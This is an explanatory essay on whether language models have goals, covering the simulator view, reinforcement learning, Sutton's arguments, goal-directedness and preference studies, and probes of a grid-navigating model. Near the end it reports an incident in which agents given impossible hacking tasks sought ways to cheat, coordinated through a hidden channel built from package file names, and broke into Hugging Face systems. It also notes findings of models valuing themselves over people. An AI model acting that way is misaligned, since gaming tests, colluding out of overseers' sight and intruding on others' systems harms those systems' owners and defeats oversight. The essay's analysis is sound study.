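Much of this text records people pursuing goals. To predict the next move in a chess game, or the next command from a programmer hunting for a bug, it helps to model what the player or programmer is trying to do. A user can exploit this ability in four steps:

1. The user writes a goal in the *prompt*, the text that the model has to continue. It might be "find the cheapest train from Leeds to York tomorrow", followed by a list of available commands.
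2. The model continues the text as someone pursuing that goal would, perhaps with a command to search a timetable.
3. An ordinary program recognises the command, carries it out and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it writes that the task is finished.

This is the kind of short program that Bengio and colleagues said could turn their Scientist AI into an agent.

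The whole system seems to have a represented goal, because if the user changes "York" to "Hull", it looks for a different train. The prompt resembles the coordinates in the maze planner in this respect. An engineer can point to the lines of the planner's code that use the coordinates to choose a move. But nobody wrote the corresponding part of a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it uses the prompt, and how reliably.

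### The simulator account

In September 2022 a writer using the name janus published the influential essay "Simulators", which described a pretrained language model as a *simulator*, a general rule for how text continues, and the characters in the text as *simulacra*. janus thought the existing categories of agent, tool and oracle did not fit such models. The essay compared a model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but do not have the person's goals. The same model can continue a story as a grandmaster or as a beginner. On this account the goals belong to the characters, and a model trained only to predict can simulate a character with any goal and with any skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

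In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave the example of a model playing twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and at the end names an object that fits its answers. If the user reruns the model from just before the end, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had thought of an object would name the same one each time. The model seems to have kept several characters possible, each with a different object in mind.

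The simulator account explains why one model can be a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another. A simulated character's actions can still have real effects. If it is connected to a bank account, for example, it can spend real money. The account describes a model best just after pretraining, when the model continues text roughly as people would have, before later training changes this behavior.

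### What training on success adds

Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. By 2022 OpenAI was rewarding its models for answers that people rated highly. More recently, companies have also rewarded models for success at tasks that a program can check, such as answering a math problem correctly or writing code that passes tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one training method in detail in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The method then adjusts the model's weights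 to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. DeepSeek applied this directly to a pretrained model, and the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

Training a model to predict text and training it to succeed can produce different behaviour. Suppose 70 per cent of people who write about a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer. A perfect predictor will give that answer 70 per cent of the time, but a model rewarded for being right will learn to avoid it, if it sometimes finds the right answer. So a model trained with such rewards isn't just a simulator of the people in its training text.

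When designers train a model on success, their goal for the model concerns results. But the model doesn't have to represent that goal, and neither does a maze robot trained by reward.

### Sutton and Patel on whether prediction is a goal

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed these models with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton in the interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton endorsed McCarthy's definition of intelligence and said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". He said that a system without goals merely behaves. Patel replied that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton answered: "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He argued that the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts, so predicting them influences nothing.

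Sutton cares about goals partly because they help a system learn. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can act and then find out whether it was right. He argued that nothing defines the right thing for a language model to say in a conversation, so the model has no truth to check its output against. He also said that these models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and he considered the two very different.

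Patel then suggested that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton largely agreed, saying that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". But he thought mathematics was a special case because it resembles ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world.

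Sutton seems right that next-token prediction is a poor candidate for a model's goal. Developers use it as the standard in pretraining, and a model can meet that standard without representing it, just as an animal can have offspring without wanting to spread its genes. But his reason applies only to pretraining, where the text is fixed. In use, each token a model produces becomes part of its input, and some tokens make a program buy a ticket or delete a file. Sutton himself had said a moment earlier that the next token is what "the actions should be". Reinforcement learning on task success also provides the standard of right and wrong that he found missing, at least during training.

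Sutton was as permissive as Legg and Hutter about what goals an agent could have. When Patel asked what reward a general learning agent should have, Sutton said that the reward function was arbitrary. He said it might be winning for a chess player, and might have to do with nuts for a squirrel.

### Sutton's earlier account of goals

Sutton had explained having a goal differently in a short 2016 essay about McCarthy's definition. He said it is a relation between a system and an observer, not really a property of the system itself. A system has a goal for a given observer if that observer finds it most useful to understand the system by its outcomes rather than its mechanism. A homeowner sees a thermostat as having the goal of keeping the house warm, while the person repairing it sees a mechanism with no goal. Sutton credited Dennett with the idea that seeing a system as having a goal is a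 stance the observer takes.

By this standard, a language model working as an agent clearly has goals. Someone who asks it to find a train can predict its behaviour far better by thinking about trains than about its billions of weights. This seems inconsistent with the 2025 claim that large language models have no goals.

The two accounts fit better if the 2025 remarks are about a model that only predicts text. An observer gains little by understanding such a model in terms of the outcomes it brings about, since its predictions change nothing. Sutton's concession about proofs fits too, because "it is looking for a proof" is a useful description of a system that keeps trying until it finds one. But in 2025 he also wanted a goal to provide feedback from which the system can keep learning. The 2016 essay has no such condition, and its thermostat doesn't learn. So by "goal" Sutton probably meant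 an attributed goal in 2016 and something more like a reward in 2025.

Another reply to Sutton is that an intelligent servant can pursue someone else's goals. A good secretary may arrange a conference on a subject that bores her, and doing it well takes intelligence. McCarthy's definition doesn't specify whose goals count. Sutton could answer that the secretary has goals of her own, such as earning a salary, and serves her employer as a means to them. This is true of secretaries, but it doesn't explain why arranging the conference would take less intelligence if she had no such motive. The secretary example works well against the claim that intelligence requires goals of one's own, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that intelligence requires some goal, whoever supplies it.

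### Sutton's later position and the results of 2026

Sutton still held this view in 2026. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview with him and the co-founder of his new company, he called having a goal "a central part of the mind". He also praised language models as an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimated that fluent use of language makes up only 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence.

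Most of his criticism now concerned learning. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an animal would. Javed acknowledged partial exceptions, such as a code-completion model that its makers update with data from many users. Frozen weights may be a serious practical limit, but they aren't a reason to deny that a model has goals, since a person with severe amnesia who can't form lasting memories can still want lunch and make it.

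Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that machines succeed in games and mathematics because people already know the rules. In Go, the program is given the effect of each move, and in formal mathematics a proof checker determines the result of each step. He had not yet seen a machine learn a model of an unfamiliar world and then plan with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a modest counterexample, since GPT-6 Astra had to discover how each game worked and in one case wrote its own planner. But the games are small, and the model kept what it learned in notes and code without changing its weights.

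The mathematical results of 2026 are much more impressive. In October, Anthropic reported an algorithm for 3-SAT. An internal Claude model had found the core of it without human input. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition. The task is to determine whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps, which is over a thousand for 10 variables and over a million for 20. Faster methods existed, but researchers widely assumed that the exponent in any method's running time must grow in proportion to *n*. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly.

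This result is compatible with what Sutton had said, because he exempted mathematics. But it counts against his description of language models as machines for "mimicking people", at least for models with this much further training. No person had written the algorithm down, so the model could not have found it just by predicting what a mathematician would say. The architecture question also matters little in such a case, because the model reached the goal people set, whether or not researchers can find a representation of that goal in its weights.

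### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully apply the ability it has. Formal tests such as the one by MacDermott and colleagues give a low score in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance possible with the model's abilities − random performance)

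A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

In the simplest task, the model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the highest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements is typically off by 0.2 centimetres.

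Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the towers it would build if it estimated every block that accurately and stacked the two that seemed tallest. If random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.6.

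Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The hardest version kept both changes and also hid the blocks' heights, so the model had to measure them.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on some tasks. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

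Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as an unwillingness to use a capability. It might also be a missing ability, because keeping track of a whole project is harder than doing each part separately, and tests of the separate parts don't measure that skill. The team could not evaluate reasoning models systematically, because those models often made up the environment's replies to their actions. The results are also old for this field, and developers have since trained models to be much more persistent.

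The experiment shows that putting a goal in the prompt is not enough to make a model use all its abilities. A prompt can influence a language model to varying degrees, whereas the coordinates completely determine the maze planner's route. The experiment can't show how the models represent a goal because it doesn't examine their internals.

### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

In the tower tasks, the researchers supplied the goal, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that models have without being given a goal. For *Utility Engineering*, they wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with A or B as the only allowed answers. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model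 chose each outcome.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so they asked about the pairs likely to be most informative and fitted a utility function to the answers. In the fitted model, each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution is below *z*. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

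Larger models were more decisive and had more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences like those of the metal-trading program. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. The team concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense", and reported some disturbing values, including cases in which a model valued itself above people.

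The method has several weaknesses. A model that must answer A or B can't answer "I don't care" or "it depends". A model that always answers A will seem indifferent once the researchers average over both orders of the options, although it may just have misread the question or have a habit of saying A. In 2025 Ariba Khan and colleagues found that small changes in the format of survey questions can change the cultural values models express. This is a reason to check that a model's preferences stay the same when researchers ask about them in a different way.

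The consistency of the models' preferences also has more than one explanation. Human writing contains fairly consistent opinions about parrots, diseases and wars, and larger models have learned them better. On the simulator account, a larger model should also be better at playing one character consistently. These explanations make the consistency less surprising, but they don't make the preferences unreal, since people also get many of their values from others.

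Survey answers can show that a model has a stable ranking of outcomes, but the larger question is whether the preferences affect anything else. A represented goal has to guide actions, and a person can have a firm opinion about which country should win a football tournament without acting on it. To show that the ranking is a set of goals, researchers would have to find that the model, while working on another task, gives something up to bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

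### A useless key and a blurred map

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a target one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from completely open layouts to mazes. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

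In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the target, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Newell, Shaw and Simon designed subgoals for this kind of problem, and the model solved it without being given a table of differences and operators.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the target, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the target 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in identical grids without a key.

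Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually help, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. An observer who knew only the prompt would have predicted most of the model's moves but not its detours. The detours resemble an overtrained rat's habit because they partly reflect what was useful in the past.

The team looked for a map inside the model by training small separate networks, called *probes*, to work out the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. It usually placed the model and the target within two cells of their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted signals identified 39 per cent of cells correctly in grids where the best probe identified 76 per cent, so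 the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form.

The blurred map helps to explain some of the mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that the model was sometimes heading for the target from its position in the decoded grid. A test based on behaviour alone would count such moves as evidence against the model having the goal.

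Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right about 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time, though this was well above the 0.1 per cent or so expected from guessing. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the grid to choosing its next step.

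These results come closer than the others to showing a represented goal, because the model contains the target's position and most of its moves fit that position. But finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers altered activity at single layers where their probes had worked, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Changing the part of the network that encodes the grid is much like showing the model another grid. Arghal and colleagues say the causal role of the map is still an open question.

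### What it means for an AI to want something

Some philosophers think we can work out what a model wants without finding anything inside it. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use *interpretationism*, a view close to Dennett's. On this view, to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that they best explain. We would then work out what a model wants by comparing interpretations of its behaviour as a whole.

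One interpretation of a chatbot is that it wants to predict the next token. This fits a pretrained model, but fits poorly once reinforcement learning has made the model give answers that people would rarely write. Another is that it has no stable desires and plays whatever character the text suggests, which explains its behaviour in fiction well. A third is that it wants to help the user, a very short description that predicts its behaviour in most ordinary conversations. For the model in the grids, the best interpretation might be that it wants to reach the target but is also drawn to keys.

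Interpretationism has the same difficulties as Dennett's view, and it implies that Block's conversation machine would have desires if its replies were good enough. Its advantage is that people can test and improve an interpretation without first working out how to read a neural network.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers came to a similar position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He recalls that in January 2025 his main argument against the danger was that an AI would need to have wants, and it was not clear that it could. He has since changed his mind. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, sets out Gowers's new reasoning as a product of three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill people if it has wants, and that it can kill them if it wants to. Gowers puts the first at "basically 100%". By a want he means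 "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and he sets aside the question of feelings.

This is an attributed goal, and a high probability follows easily from the definition. The same definition arguably implies that a chess program wants things, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second and third probabilities. Cheung defends the usage by pointing out that people already say "the cat wants in" when it scratches at the door, without first asking what it feels. Cheung distinguishes a weak way of describing AI in human terms, which is used only to predict what it will do, from a strong way, which assumes it is like a person in every respect. The strong way can also make people too relaxed, because they may assume that an AI won't go to great lengths to pass a pointless test, since no sensible person would.

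An incident in July 2026 suggests that this would be a mistake. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to Cheung, the developers had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages and that it could communicate through the names of files there, so it asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, and some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

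Gowers thinks such incidents show that AI can have wants of the kind people were worried about. They certainly meet William James's test, since the agents kept to a fixed end and found another way to reach it when the direct way was blocked. The exact end is harder to identify. Cheung thinks a model trained with a reward wants the reward, but it may instead want something that usually accompanied the reward in training, such as finishing the task or passing a check. The useless key is a small example of how such associations can influence a model. Researchers can test these interpretations because they predict different behaviour when getting the reward and doing the task require different actions.

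Other writers object to this way of talking. Salvaggio's *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026) complains that the industry habitually reads intentions into its models' behavior. One example is a former Anthropic researcher's description of the models in the Hugging Face incident as trying to "understand" how they would be graded. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that stories about AI with a will to survive tell us more about people than about language models. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers "nothing much".

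Talk of rogue agents risks distracting from the people who set impossible tasks and trained the agents to persist. But attributing a goal to a system doesn't excuse its makers, just as saying that a dog wanted the sausages doesn't excuse the owner who let it into the shop. Engineers who refuse to attribute goals to such agents may also find it harder to predict what the agents will do when a task turns out to be impossible.

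A more precise form of the objection is that AI systems have goals, but not goals of their own. Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) makes its answer depend on whether agents have goals of their own. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed the idea furthest, in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He accepts that both organisms and AI agents act for purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he argues that an organism's purposes are its own, while those of current AI agents come from outside them, even when an AI pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. He does not base this distinction on organisms being made of living tissue, and he sees tiny hints that AI could develop purposes of its own. He would prefer developers to build increasingly powerful tools instead.

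This distinction matters for ethics, since harming something with purposes of its own may wrong it in a way that switching off a tool does not. It matters less for predicting behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were working on a test that people had given them, and they still broke in.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) also argues that a system becomes more of an agent by keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at one purpose, as well as by representing goals in more sophisticated ways. Most accounts of AI agency overlook this unity. A pretrained model that can continue text as any character has very little of it. A model that moves towards a useless key on its way to the target has more, and one that searches for a single proof until it finds it has more still.
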